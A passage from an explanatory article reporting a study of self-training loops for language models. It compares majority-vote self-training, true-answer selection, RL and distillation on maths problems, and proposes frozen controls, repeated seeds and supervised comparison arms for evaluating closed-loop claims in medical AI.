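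Xu and colleagues therefore pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 answers per problem, and tested statistically whether each problem's solve rate had risen after training. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model, the same test showed no improvements in any of the 11 trials.

They then compared several kinds of training over three rounds. All used the same stream of problems. Each kept a similar number of examples per round, except the RL run, which learned from every attempt. The last column covers 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

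| Training | Change in AIME accuracy, points | Rarely solved problems that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, chosen by majority vote (3 runs) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own solutions, chosen by true answers | +1.8 | 2 |
| RL with majority vote as the reward | +1.6 | 1 |
| Distillation from a 120-billion-parameter model (3 runs) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

In a regression that controlled for overall gain, distillation still had an extra effect on rarely solved problems and majority-vote training had none, so distillation's larger overall gain doesn't explain the difference.

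The second row matters for medicine because the answer key came from outside the loop. The key helped the model choose among its own solutions, but it took the teacher's worked solutions to show the model how to solve problems it almost never got right. For a diagnosis that a model rarely makes, a clinician's explanation may help more than marking another of its answers wrong.

### What the model lost

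Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. To make such losses easy to see, Xu and colleagues assembled 1,163 maths problems that the model solved roughly half the time before training. They counted a problem as lost if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts before training and in fewer than about 41% afterwards.

The model gained 149 problems and lost 106 when trained on solutions chosen using the true answers, and gained 145 and lost 88 when they were chosen by majority vote. Untrained models, evaluated the same number of times, typically appeared to gain ten and lose eight. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 and 4.0 points respectively, so an ordinary test would have shown only an improvement. More than half of the losses were larger than any change in an untrained model's solve rate. The problems were borderline by design, so the share lost doesn't apply to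 medical questions in general.

The loop's own statistics can look healthy during a collapse. In one RL run, the majority vote on training problems became more unanimous and more accurate between the first and second rounds, with accuracy rising from 77.9% to 85.1%. Meanwhile, the share of AIME answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96% as the model fell into endless repetition. All three RL runs on that stream ended this way. Checking a sample of labels against an outside answer key can reveal R-Zero's label decay, but it would not reveal this collapse because the labels were improving.

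Several comparisons were inconclusive. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved in 1,408 attempts, distillation improved results on five and self-training on two, counting any problem that improved in at least one run. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.35). On the rarely solved problems from 2026, which the model can't have seen in pretraining, distillation improved results on six and self-training on two (p = 0.17). These results therefore don't establish that distillation taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

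Xu and colleagues also could not determine whether majority voting destroys more than selection by true answers. When they repeatedly tested the same models to see whether self-training weakens refusals of harmful requests, they measured changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, so they conclude only that any effect is smaller than about 11 points. The study covers one model family and three short rounds in which training adjusted only a small set of added weights, and longer training might have a larger effect.

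### Four checks for a closed-loop claim

A frozen control shows how much apparent learning comes from measurement alone. It must go through the same evaluation as the trained model, with the same number of answers and the same rule for counting gains. This can take almost no extra work, because every run starts by evaluating the untrained model. But a few repetitions aren't enough. With four, the estimated false rate under the two-answer rule could fall anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, and Xu and colleagues needed nine repetitions to get within two points of their best estimate.

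Researchers should also repeat the training with at least three random seeds. On the same 175 borderline problems, majority-vote training lost 0.55 problems for each one gained in its first run, then 1.53 and 1.33 in the next two. A researcher who stopped after the first run would have reported that the method gains more problems than it loses. Sampling more answers from that one model would not have revealed the error.

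Comparing the loop with an outside-supervised arm shows what the loop saves or loses. Both should use the same starting model, questions and amount of training. The supervised arm is useful in two versions: one uses true labels to select among the model's own answers, and the other trains the model on solutions from an expert or a stronger model. If the loop matches the first but not the second, better grading won't help much, and experts' time would be better spent writing solutions. In medicine, the supervised arm could use the few hundred labelled cases that a hospital already has.

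Finally, papers should report both gains and losses for each disease, because a higher average can hide worse performance on rare diagnoses. For example, after RSIMed's RL stage, the model failed 98 cases that the SFT model had solved. Evaluating the SFT model a second time would show how many of those 98 reflect forgetting and how many would have changed without RL.
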